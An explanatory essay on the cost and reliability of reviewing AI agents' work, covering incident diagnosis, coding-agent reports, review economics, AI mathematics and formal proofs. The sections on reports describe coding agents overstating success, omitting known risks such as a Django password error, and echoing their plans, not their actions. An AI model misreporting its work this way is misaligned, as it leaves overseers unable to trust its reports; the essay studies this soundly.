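When a large online service fails, an on-call engineer needs to know which part to repair before anyone writes a patch. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied how agents find that part, using 500 deliberately caused faults in TrainTicket, a test application made of many microservices. The agents had to name the service where the fault began, working from logs, measurements and traces (records of how requests pass between services). Nine agent systems ran on the same Qwen model, and one of them also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, for a total of 5,000 runs.

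Accuracy ranged from 42.6% to 79.6% with Qwen and was 90.0% with Sonnet. Most of the Qwen agents did worse when the fault was far from the visible symptom, but Sonnet showed no such decline. Claude Code running on Qwen found 89.5% of faults two steps away from the service raising the alarm, but only 57.1% of those five steps away.

One wrong diagnosis comes from a different system, an online shop, where the researchers tested an agent running on the Doubao model:

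1. A storage machine had a disk fault, but the only visible symptom was that some customer requests became very slow.
2. The agent looked for services with unusual readings and found the one that serves advertisements. Its readings are always noisy, even when it is healthy.
3. The agent didn't compare these readings with a period before the incident, which would have shown that they were normal for that service. It also didn't check whether they had changed before the requests slowed down.
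4. It never looked at the storage machines, and it gave up on one source of evidence after a query failed or came back empty.
5. It named the advertising service as the cause.

An engineer who trusted this answer would have worked on a healthy service while the disk kept failing. Restarting the advertising service might have seemed to help if the slow requests eased around the same time by chance. The agent had access to the evidence in both runs, but it checked the storage machines and found the disk only after the researchers added prompts that made it survey the available data and audit its own reasoning.

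Lu and colleagues also examined 154 wrong diagnoses by one agent system. The two models, Qwen and Sonnet, failed in different ways. Qwen often didn't gather the evidence it needed. In 68% of its failures, it claimed that a fault had spread from one service to another without testing that link, and in 52% it made no comparison with the healthy state. Sonnet more often had the evidence and misread it. In 86% of its 50 failures, it misinterpreted a reading, for instance by confusing the service that made a request with the one that received it. A reviewer would therefore need to check Qwen's work for missing queries and Sonnet's for misread results.

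Longer investigations were not more reliable. Sonnet's wrong diagnoses took an average of 38 rounds of queries, compared with 31 for its correct ones. A long run is a mild warning sign, though it may only mean that the fault was hard to find.

An agent can also produce its own misleading evidence. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that tested a connection between two services on the wrong port. The connection failed, and the agent could then treat the failure as a symptom of the incident and build a diagnosis on it. The final report can cite a real command and a real error message, so a reader has to notice the wrong port number to see that the test was meaningless.

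### Right diagnoses with too little evidence

Wang and colleagues recorded 754 faults as snapshots of two cloud applications, so that all eleven models could investigate the same incidents. For every fault, they also listed the facts an investigator would have to establish to justify the diagnosis, with alternatives where different facts could support the same conclusion.

GPT-5 correctly named both the faulty component and the type of fault in 68% of cases, but about half of these diagnoses lacked some of the necessary evidence. The table shows its results on OnlineBoutique, one of the two applications.

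| | Correct diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Complete evidence | 34.9% | 3.9% |
| Incomplete evidence | 33.1% | 28.1% |

On OnlineBoutique, GPT-5 was right in 90% of cases (34.9 / (34.9 + 3.9)) when it had collected all the evidence, and in 54% when it hadn't. On the other application, the figures were 96% and 49%. As a yes-or-no signal, complete evidence has an AUROC of about 0.70 on OnlineBoutique. That is higher than GPT-5.2-Codex's 0.58 when reviewing finished patches for Kaddour and colleagues, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

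Checking whether an agent gathered complete evidence looks like a promising way to sort good diagnoses from bad ones, but completeness partly reflects how hard the fault is. GPT-5 gathered complete evidence for 59% of the easy faults on OnlineBoutique and only 18% of the medium ones. The researchers also knew the right answer when they listed the necessary facts, whereas an engineer in a live incident has no such list. Weaker models also benefit less from complete evidence. Qwen3-14B collected everything it needed and still reached the wrong conclusion in 21.7% of the OnlineBoutique cases.

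An engineer can at least check whether the agent looked at the thing it blames. In one case, the response time of a product catalogue service rose from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds. The agent correctly reported an artificial delay in the service's code, which contained an instruction to wait for three seconds. But the agent had never opened the code. It had seen slow responses and no relevant errors, and it chose the diagnosis from a list of possible fault types supplied with the task. If the delay had come from somewhere else, the same reasoning could have produced an equally confident wrong answer.

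Wang and colleagues checked 100 of these correct but poorly supported investigations by three models. In 73, the agent had stopped at a revealing error message without tracing it to the faulty setting or component. In 22, it had guessed among several explanations that fit the evidence. Only 5 had established the cause by a valid route that the researchers had not listed. Scoring only the final answer gives full credit for all 100, so accuracy figures for diagnosis partly measure how well models guess from familiar symptoms.

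### Reports that claim too much

Most sessions with coding agents produce something useful. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions that developers agreed to share, a language model rated the success of 87.5% of sessions at 50 or more. That is a low threshold, and the transcripts it rated contain the agents' own claims of success. The figure still helps balance collections of failures, and it means that a false claim often appears in a report on work that is mostly real.

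Yang and colleagues, who drew their reports from the same collection, also examined 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were false or unsupported. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated its success, for instance by saying that a feature worked when the agent's records didn't show this. The rest included misreported observations, evidence about something else, and faulty technical explanations. Users may be more likely to challenge a feature that visibly fails than a wrong explanation, so overstated success could make up a smaller share of all false or unsupported claims.

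Resolving these problems took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.71 minutes of the agent's time, excluding pauses while the user read or tested. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in other sessions. Yang and colleagues note that misreporting made up a growing share of the problems in the sessions Tang and colleagues studied.

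### Reports that leave things out

A report can mislead without containing a false statement. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with the logs of their actions, again using SWE-chat, with 5,851 sessions and 355,942 actions. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven, and a model that read only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log.

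Much of this omission is harmless, because developers don't need a list of every file the agent opened. It is more troubling that reports covered about the same share of the work whether or not a developer later had to correct it, so a report's completeness doesn't indicate whether the work is sound. Reports also resembled the agent's original plan more closely as the work departed from it. A developer who reads such a report may mistake what the agent planned for what it did.

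Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to count false claims by having a language model decide whether the log supported each claim. They judged 99 of the claims by hand and found 63 unsupported. The model had accepted 37 of those 63. They reported that the model's check had failed and drew no conclusions about how common false claims are. The sample contained only claims that simple rules couldn't match to the log, so 63 out of 99 is not an estimate for reports in general.

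In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a reader can learn from an agent's reports. An agent worked on 37 tasks from SWE-bench Verified in four stages: investigating the problem, writing a fix, running tests and assessing the remaining risks. After each stage, a model wrote questions about the state of the work, such as what had failed and what the agent had assumed. A reader model then answered them twice, once from the reports so far and once from the full record. It got 52.0% right from the reports and 92.7% from the full record.

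The questions were drawn from the record, which favours a reader who has it, and many concern details a supervisor doesn't need. But the gap shrank only slightly, from 40.7 to 36.1 points, for questions that two models both judged relevant to a supervisor's decisions. It was still 34.8 points at the end of the 30 tasks in which the fix passed the hidden tests, even though the agent had just been explicitly asked to assess the risks. A successful repair can therefore come with a report that omits much of what a careful reviewer would want to know.

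In a Django task, the agent noticed that its change could cause errors on sites with certain custom user accounts. If someone changed their password and then visited the site from another device, the site might return a server error instead of logging them out. The agent didn't convey this in its progress reports, so a developer reading them would have had no reason to test for it.

More often, the reports were vague. Two people examined a sample of the information the reader had failed to recover, and estimated that the report had mentioned it without enough detail in 55% to 59% of cases and omitted it in 34% to 42%. In another Django task, the agent wrote two test scripts with different purposes, but the report mentioned only a test with a fake version of a database tool. Adding the evidence behind a missing point to a report helped the reader, but merely mentioning the point didn't help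 at all.

The reader's score rose by about eight points when a model with access to the full record rewrote the reports at about the same total length, so length was not the main obstacle either. Showing the reader everything that had appeared in the terminal raised the score to 73.6%, but gave it about four times as much text to read.

The agents could answer 93.6% of the questions when the researchers asked them directly. The developer with the first Django patch could probably have learned about the password problem by asking what happens on a second device, but nothing in the reports would have prompted that question.

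## What does it cost to review many proposals, and when is the cost worth paying?

Agents' reports often leave out information that reviewers need, so reviewers usually have to examine the proposal itself to judge whether it is sound. If each review takes half an hour, two hundred proposals take two and a half working weeks. A team can avoid some of this work by sorting the proposals before anyone reads them, or by acting on some of them unread.

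### The price of one good idea

Suppose an agent produces 200 research ideas, 10% of which are good, and a person needs 30 minutes to judge each idea. The person would spend 100 hours judging them all and find 20 good ones, which is 5 hours per good idea.

A filter can shorten the list. It might be a test, a second model or a cutoff on the agent's own scores. If the base rate is b, and the filter keeps a share t of the good ideas and a share f of the bad ones, then the share of good ideas among those it passes is

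precision = bt / (bt + f(1 − b))

A filter with t = 0.6 and f = 0.15 keeps 12 of the 20 good ideas and 27 of the 180 bad ones. Nobody reads the 8 good ideas it discards. The person now reads 39 ideas in 19.5 hours. Precision is 31%, and finding each good idea takes about 1.6 hours.

Whether to filter depends on how much a good idea is worth. Reading the 161 rejected ideas would take 80.5 hours, or about 10 hours for each of the 8 good ones. If a good idea is worth more than 10 hours of work, the person should read everything. If it is worth between 1.6 and 10 hours, reading only the filtered list is better, and below 1.6 hours even that isn't worthwhile. A filter for small code clean-ups can therefore be much stricter than one for possible medical treatments.

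The filter multiplies the odds that an idea is good by t/f, which is 4 here, whatever the base rate. But when good ideas are rare, even four times the odds leaves mostly bad ones:

| Base rate | Precision after filtering | Hours per good idea, unfiltered | Hours per good idea, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 50 | 12.9 |
| 10% | 31% | 5 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 80% | 1 | 0.6 |

Agents' own scores can make a much weaker filter than the one in the example. As a yes-or-no signal, that filter has an AUROC of 0.725, while GPT-5.2-Codex had 0.58 when it reviewed its own finished patches in a study by Kaddour and colleagues. A yes-or-no filter with an AUROC of 0.58 that kept the same 60% of good ideas would also keep 44% of the bad ones. The person would read 91 ideas and spend 3.8 hours per good one. That is still better than 5 hours without a filter, but the team would lose the same 8 good ideas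 and save 54 hours instead of 80.

### When to skip a review

A user can also accept a proposal without reading it. The ten-patch example weighed the expected loss from doing so against the cost of a review, and the same comparison gives a general rule. Let p be the probability that the proposal is correct, L the loss from an error that gets through and c the cost of checking. If the check always finds the error, it makes sense to skip the review when

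(1 − p) × L < c

If an undetected error loses the user 4 hours and a check takes half an hour, checking is worthwhile when a patch has less than an 87.5% chance of working. When the agent states 90%, the expected loss from not checking is 0.4 hours, so the user skips the check. But if only 45% of the patches the agent rates at 90% actually work, the expected loss is 2.2 hours. A user who believes the stated figure therefore loses an average of 1.7 hours more per patch than one who checks.

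Correcting the figure prevents this loss, but it saves review time only if some proposals are more than 87.5% likely to be correct and the agent's scores identify them. After recalibration, GPT-5.2-Codex's scores in the patch experiments were all close to its success rate of 35%. A user applying the 87.5% threshold would therefore check every patch, just as they would without the scores.

Checks can also miss errors. If a check finds only a share d of them, the left side of the rule becomes (1 − p) × d × L. If d is 50%, the break-even probability falls to 75%, so a poor check is worth making less often, even though it lets more errors through.

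*Do LLMs know what they're capable of?*, a forum post that preceded the paper by Barkan and colleagues, compares using a model's estimates unchanged with correcting them first. As in the nine-contract experiment, a success earned 1, a failure lost 1 and half the tasks were solvable. Unlike in that experiment, the model only estimated its chance of success, and a fixed cutoff determined which contracts were accepted.

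If GPT-4.1's estimates of its chance of success were accurate, any contract with an estimate above 50% would be worth accepting. But the estimates were so overconfident that every contract passed this cutoff. GPT-4.1 failed half of them and made no profit. When the researchers used its actual results to choose the most profitable cutoff, it earned about 0.1 per contract. Accepting only the contracts it could complete would have raised this to 0.5.

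The profit per contract in this setting is 0.5t − 0.5f, where t and f are the shares of solvable and unsolvable tasks accepted. A profit of 0.1 therefore means the best cutoff accepted solvable tasks only 20 percentage points more often than unsolvable ones. Even that gap is slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the cutoff using the same results they used to calculate the profit.

The corrected estimates beat chance only when the tasks were neither too easy nor too hard for the model. It is hard to do better than accepting every contract when the model can solve nearly everything, or than declining every contract when it can solve almost nothing. Likewise, a modest ability to tell good patches from bad is most useful when the average patch is close to the break-even point.

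### How long to keep looking

A reviewer also has to decide when to stop. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) adapts a model of this decision from the mathematics of searching for hidden objects. A draft contains an important error with probability q. If it does, a reviewer who checks for V minutes finds the error with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. An error the reviewer finds takes R minutes to repair, and one the reviewer misses takes up C minutes later.

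The first minute of checking finds an error with a probability of about q/κ, and finding it saves C − R minutes. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if the error rate is above

q† = κ / (C − R)

Above this rate, the reviewer should continue until the chance that the draft contains an undiscovered error has fallen to q†. This takes

V = κ × ln(q / q†)

In Lijo's example, searching takes 5 minutes on average, repair takes 10 minutes, and the time lost later is 600 minutes, which puts q† at 0.85%. The table applies these figures to a model that is wrong 10% of the time. It shows the results when the reviewer knows this error rate and when the reviewer believes it is ten times lower or higher.

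| Believed error rate | Time spent checking | Drafts with an error that gets through | Extra time lost overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (correct) | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 8.5% | 33.5 minutes |
| 100% | 23.9 minutes | 0.08% | 7.0 minutes |

The reviewer who trusts the model too much appears about 12 minutes faster on each draft, because the missed errors cause problems later, often for someone else. Trusting the model too much also causes nearly five times as much loss as trusting it too little by the same factor.

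In the model, a reviewer who knows the agent's error rate gets the final error rate down to 0.85% whether the drafts are wrong 10% or 30% of the time, because they spend less time checking better drafts. A better agent therefore makes the work faster but no more accurate, until its error rate falls below q† and the reviewer stops checking. The exact result depends on Lijo's assumption about how quickly people find errors, but under any such assumption, trusting the agent too much saves time and lets more errors through.

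Lijo tested part of this on AI reviewers, giving them short briefs with nine figures each that another AI had drafted from company filings. When told that the drafter made errors one-tenth as often as it did, the reviewers checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when they knew the true rate. They tended to check either everything or nothing, whereas the model predicts a smoother response. The experiment used one AI model with explicit costs in its prompt, so it is weak evidence of how people behave.

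A team has to check an agent's work to know whether its error rate is below the break-even point. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%, the team would need to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. For the four-hour patch, which has a break-even error rate of 12.5%, 23 correct patches in a row would be enough. But an agent with a 5% error rate, well below break-even, has only a 31% chance of getting 23 right in a row, so most teams with such an agent would have to check many more before they could stop.

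### Seven hundred Erdős problems

Google DeepMind's *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail what it takes to sort a large batch of proposals. Over a week in December 2025, the team ran an agent called Aletheia, built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, on the 700 problems then listed as open on Thomas Bloom's website, which catalogues conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős left unproved.

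The team had too few experts to read 700 answers, so a verifier inside the agent filtered them first and marked 212 as potentially correct. A group of mathematicians, most of them working outside their speciality, then read these quickly and narrowed them to 27 candidates, accepting that some of their judgements might be wrong. Specialists on the team examined the 27 carefully and consulted outside experts when a solution was correct but might not be new.

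The final verdicts on the 212 answers were:

| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for a version of the problem that Erdős didn't intend | 50 |
| Correct and relevant to the intended problem | 13 |
| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 |

Of the 13 relevant answers, 5 pointed to a solution already in the literature, and 3 gave a solution that the agent seemed to have found independently but that others had already published. The remaining 5 appeared to be new, but 3 of those solved only part of a problem.

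The verifier's precision depends on what the team was looking for. Of the 200 answers that people could grade, 31.5% were technically correct, 6.5% were relevant and 2.5% appeared to be new. A team looking for new results had to judge an average of 40 answers to find one that appeared to be new.

The verifier accepted at least 22% of the wrong answers. This figure assumes that the other 488 attempts all produced wrong answers, so the true share is higher if some were correct or produced no answer. Calculating how many correct answers the verifier rejected would require grading the rejected answers.

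Feng and colleagues spent more time finding out whether each solution already existed and whether it addressed the intended question than judging whether the proofs were correct. During these checks, the number of apparently new results fell from a high of 9 to 5. The agent, Aletheia, often misread a technical term that has several valid meanings, because nobody had told it which conventions the website used. In other cases the problem statement was wrong. For problem 75, the agent correctly solved a non-trivial problem as the website stated it. The website had copied the statement accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but outside experts explained that Erdős had misstated the problem there.

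Checks of this kind make the average review time a poor guide to the total effort. Suppose a first reading took half an hour for each of the 212 answers, and the full investigation took ten hours for each of the 27 candidates. The first stage would take 106 hours and the second 270, even though the second covers an eighth as many answers. Each new result would take about 75 hours of review. A better filter for wrong proofs would shorten the first stage but barely change the second.

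Feng and colleagues judged that none of the five new solutions would merit a research paper on its own, and that some were at the level of a graduate exercise. One did lead to a paper after mathematicians and AI systems generalized it together. They also point out that claims about AI speeding up science usually count the successes and leave out the time people spend checking failures, correcting subtle errors and searching for earlier work.

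The run measures review work better than it measures mathematical ability. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, because the 13 include solutions found in the literature and some of the 700 problems were not really open. Later records of AI activity on Erdős problems include about 60 entries with no significant human involvement and no known earlier solution, and about twice as many in which people played a significant part.

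Flawed problem statements may be less common elsewhere. A separate project used formal proofs, which a computer can check, to settle conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences. *OEIS Open* (2026) reports that a person reviewed all 44 results and found no misstated conjectures.

### More code, longer queues

Software companies face the same problem every day, because most have a programmer's colleague approve a pull request (a proposed set of code changes) before it enters the product. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University studied how this process changed when companies adopted AI agents. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that their data covered 300 million work events at more than 700 companies between 2021 and March 2026.

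After companies adopted agents, they produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests. According to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, the average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose 49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days. Reviewers asked for changes almost twice as often, and each request drew 35% more comments. The share of employees who reviewed code rose 14%. Yet Chen and Stratton found no statistically significant rise in the rate at which companies completed the features and other tasks in their planning systems, and the tasks had not become larger or more complex.

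The two increases multiply, because the number of open requests in a steady queue equals the arrival rate times how long each request stays open. With 23% more requests that each stay open 49% longer, a company has about 83% more requests open at any time.

These figures measure waiting as well as work. A request open for ten days may have received only an hour of attention, so the rise of three and a half days doesn't show how much longer people spent reviewing. AI tools left 23.3% of the review comments by March 2026, which may account for part of the increase in comments. The higher rate of requested changes is stronger evidence of extra work, since someone has to make each change and someone usually has to review the result.

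Not finding a significant rise in finished work also doesn't prove there was none. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) reports Chen and Stratton's caution that many companies adopted agents recently and are still learning how to use them. They expect much of the bottleneck to shrink if AI-written code improves enough to need less manual review, but their data do not yet show this. An earlier version of their paper, with data on 100,000 engineers, looked more favourable. Jellyfish, which supplied the data, summarized that version as showing faster coding with no apparent loss of quality.

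Research on developers who use GitHub, a site for sharing code, shows a similar gap between writing code and releasing it. Agents that edit code alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741% and pull requests by 65%, but releases by only 20%, according to IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* Lines of code exaggerate the gain, since agents may simply write longer code. But releases also rose less than pull requests, which suggests that a step after writing limits the whole process.

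Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This means that when AI effort becomes 1% cheaper relative to human effort, companies use only 0.25% more of it relative to human effort, because the two are hard to exchange. In a standard economic model with this elasticity and equal weight on both kinds of effort, output is

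Y = (0.5 × A⁻³ + 0.5 × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is AI effort and H is human effort. Starting from 1 for each, doubling A raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited amount of AI effort would raise it by only 26% unless people did more as well. The equal weights are an assumption chosen for simplicity, but with any weights the human share of the work sets a ceiling.

Review time alone can limit how much AI speeds up work. OpenAI announced that leading models could complete the tasks in GDPval, its benchmark of professional work, roughly 100 times faster than experts. Lijo points out that the benchmark's paper reports a speedup of only 1.12 to 1.39 times for GPT-5 once an expert reviews the output and redoes what fails. Even if every output were perfect, review would limit the speedup to 3.6 times, which implies that review takes about 28% of the time an expert would need to do the whole task.

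### The company that doubled its output

One company got much more code through review with no visible damage. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 a month to 44.3.

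Total volume rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The company coped largely by having people review less. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

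The amount of careful review increased, which these percentages don't show. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 by April 2026. If the shares apply to the same periods, the number with written comments from a person rose from 39 to about 65, but the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

The share of the company's pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, when it should have risen if skipping reviews had let more serious errors through. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change. The share of pull requests that were eventually merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues regard as essentially stable.

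This is the best evidence here that companies can safely skip some reviews. Under the skip rule, we would expect this result if developers mostly skipped reviewing changes that were likely to be right or easy to undo. Automated reviewers could also explain it if they caught the problems people no longer looked for.

Reversals are a crude measure of quality, though. A company reverses a change only when somebody notices a problem and decides that undoing the change is the best response. The maintainers in METR's study objected to many patches because of poor style or ignored conventions, and flaws like these tend to make later work harder without causing a reversal. He and colleagues treat their measures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out some harm to quality, because the measures may miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. They also expect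 the company to be an unusually favourable case, because it didn't limit spending on AI tools and had many new repositories.

The results are compatible with those of Chen and Stratton, though the two studies give different impressions. He et al. had no data from the company's issue tracker, so they couldn't test whether twice as many pull requests led to more finished features. The company also avoided some of the delay by merging some changes without human review. Even so, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same authors. They received about 9% more comments but went through no more rounds of revision, which suggests that reviewers needed longer to understand them. These changes may also have been more complex in ways that size doesn't capture.

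### What an agent's work costs

The fee for running an agent is a small part of the expense. At He's company, spending on Claude Code reached $856 per developer per month in April 2026, or about $19 for each of 44.3 pull requests. If a reviewer's time costs the company $100 an hour, 12 minutes of review costs slightly more than that.

Monthly spending per developer grew about 20-fold from $42 in July 2025, while the number of pull requests per developer grew only 1.7-fold.

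Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, found a similarly loose connection at JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools. They compared the commits (saved sets of code changes) of 404 engineers over five weeks with the number of tokens their agents used. Model providers charge by the token, which is a small piece of text. In weeks when an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, they made only about 10% more commits. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, heavy users used 39 to 240 times as many tokens as light users.

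Much of this difference reflects other kinds of work. In a separate survey of 412 employees, people in technical roles reported using agents for tasks such as analysis, research and planning in nearly nine out of ten of their evaluations. These uses also produce proposals, but nobody has to approve a diagnosis or a plan the way a colleague approves a pull request, so the engineer who asked for it may be the only person who checks it.

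Agarwal and colleagues consider the time engineers spent instructing agents and checking the results to be the larger cost, but they did not measure it. An agent can therefore appear to get cheaper in a budget that tracks only tokens, even as engineers spend more hours on its output.

### Choosing what to check first

The skip rule assumes that a reviewer has time for every check that is worth making. When reviewers have twice the load, some worthwhile checks won't happen, and the best use of an hour is the check that prevents the largest expected loss per hour:

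priority = (1 − p) × L / c

| Change | Chance it is wrong | Loss if wrong | Time to check | Loss avoided per hour of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment code | 5% | 100 hours | 1 hour | 5 hours |
| Page layout | 40% | 2 hours | 30 minutes | 1.6 hours |
| Help text | 20% | 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.4 hours |

A reviewer with unlimited time would check the payment code and the page layout, but skip the help text because checking it takes more effort than it saves. A reviewer with only one hour should spend it on the payment code, even though that change is the most likely to be correct. An agent's confidence can help estimate the first column but not the second, so a reviewer who sorted the queue by confidence alone would check the page layout first.

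He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and monitor the code that people no longer read. Randomly checking a few of the skipped changes would also show whether the estimates in the first column are still right.

### Security flaws by the thousand

AI-written security reports create review work for people who didn't ask for it. Suppose a stranger can have a model write a report for $1, and a software project pays $500 for a real flaw. Sending the report is profitable if it has more than a 0.2% chance of being right. If 1% of such reports are right and each takes half an hour to assess, the project's maintainers spend 50 hours to find one real flaw. The sender has no reason to filter more strictly, because the maintainers do the reviewing. Scientific American reports that some open-source projects have seen more low-quality AI submissions,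 which take up their core developers' time.

OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits organized Patch the Planet so that maintainers would not have to spend time reviewing false alarms. Tech Trenches' *AI Finds the Holes*, an engineer's blog post critical of the industry's claims, describes the launch in June 2026. In the first week, models searched 19 open-source projects and the organizers submitted 64 pull requests. Trail of Bits engineers assessed every finding before a maintainer saw it, and OpenAI's engineers reproduced the evidence and confirmed the flaws in the real code, so the false alarms took up the two companies' time instead.

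Even accurate proposals take time to review. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with its Mythos model and counted 23,019 possible issues. It then assessed some of the serious ones, and more than nine in ten were real. Those it assessed were a small share of the total, so the rest may be less reliable. Even if all the issues were real, spending half an hour on each would take about 11,500 hours, or nearly six years for one full-time engineer, before any repairs began.

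Attackers used only about 1% of the flaws publicly listed in 2025, according to figures from the security company VulnCheck cited by Tech Trenches. If a reported flaw has a 90% chance of being real and a 1% chance of being used, and an attack would waste 1,000 hours, then it is worth spending up to 9 hours on the report. The 1% is an average, and a flaw in a widely used login system deserves far more time than one in an obscure tool. It could also rise, because attackers can search the same code with similar models.

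Anthropic found that maintainers had become the bottleneck, and that repairing flaws was harder than finding them. It now sends each project only as many findings as its maintainers can handle, so some flaws that Anthropic has found stay unrepaired.

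## Can automated checks do the filtering instead of people?

Maintainers can't read every patch and report that agents produce, but a computer can check them all. How much reading this saves depends on what passing a check shows about a proposal. A formal proof rules out any gap in the reasoning, but asking the model that made the proposal whether it is sure may catch very few errors.

### Formal proof

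A proof assistant such as Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A person or a model writes a theorem and its proof as code, and Lean checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If the check succeeds, the theorem is true as stated in the code, regardless of who or what wrote the proof.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI included Lean proofs for many results and warned that the others could contain errors. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof.

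Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three over a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The three withdrawals are weak evidence of the overall error rate, because nobody could have read the whole collection carefully in a day.

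Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. Using Lean as a filter in this way would have held back more than half of the main results. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the collection to be correct or repairable, so many of the results held back would have been good. But he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and he is concerned about the results that Lean has not checked.

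### Proving the right statement

A Lean proof can differ from the written proof it accompanies. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and published a 166-page paper with Lean code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the paper and the code don't match. One lemma in OpenAI's paper controls the first m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument.

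Their simplest example shows how this can happen. The theorem says that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. This is true, because p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1). The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. Astra found the right factors and returned a correct Lean proof. A user who saw only that Lean accepted the code might conclude that the original argument was sound.

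Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch matters more to a mathematician who wants to use the lemma in other work, because Lean has checked only a weaker version of it.

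The three researchers also argue that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. Their claim covers every possible text, so an expert can still compare one theorem with its translation. To trust the theorem, the expert has to read the formal statement and the definitions it relies on, but not the proof. This is usually much less work than reading the proof too, but the expert must know what the statement is supposed to mean.

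In Google DeepMind's run on the Erdős problems, most of the technically correct answers solved a version of the problem that Erdős didn't intend. A proof assistant would have accepted a correct formal proof of each of these answers.

The same applies to software. Suppose a programmer proves that a sorting function always returns a list in the right order. A function that always returns an empty list also meets this condition, so the programmer must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Few bug reports come with a complete description of what the program should do, so teams usually rely on tests.

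### Tests

A reproduction test triggers the reported fault, so it fails on the broken program. If it passes after the repair, the fault no longer occurs on that input. *Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a passing test shows about a repair. The study used 50 bugs at Google found by sanitizers, which are tools that watch a running program for problems such as memory errors. An agent made 20 attempts to fix each bug, and the researchers compared the patches with the real fix by hand.

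On average across bugs, only half of the patches that passed the reproduction test were correct. Team Atlanta found a lower share of wrong patches, but it used newer models, and the patches also had to pass the project's other tests.

A project's existing tests are weaker still. They check that a patch hasn't broken behaviour somebody thought to test, but the program usually passed them while it had the bug, so a patch that changes nothing would pass too. On another 174 bugs, which people had reported, 11% of the agent's attempts succeeded. Discarding patches that didn't build or that broke existing tests raised the average success rate only to 14%. Patches that pass can also be unacceptable for reasons that tests don't cover, as METR's maintainers found.

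### A verifier trained on past runs

A team that knows how past runs turned out can train a small model to predict which new ones have failed. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, start from the probability that the agent's language model gave to each token it wrote. They reduce these probabilities to 48 numbers that describe the whole run:

- How confidence changed from one step to the next.
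- How much it varied within each step.
- How confident the model was at the first and last steps.
- How many steps the run took and how much the model wrote.

The trained model combines them in a single formula:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + a))

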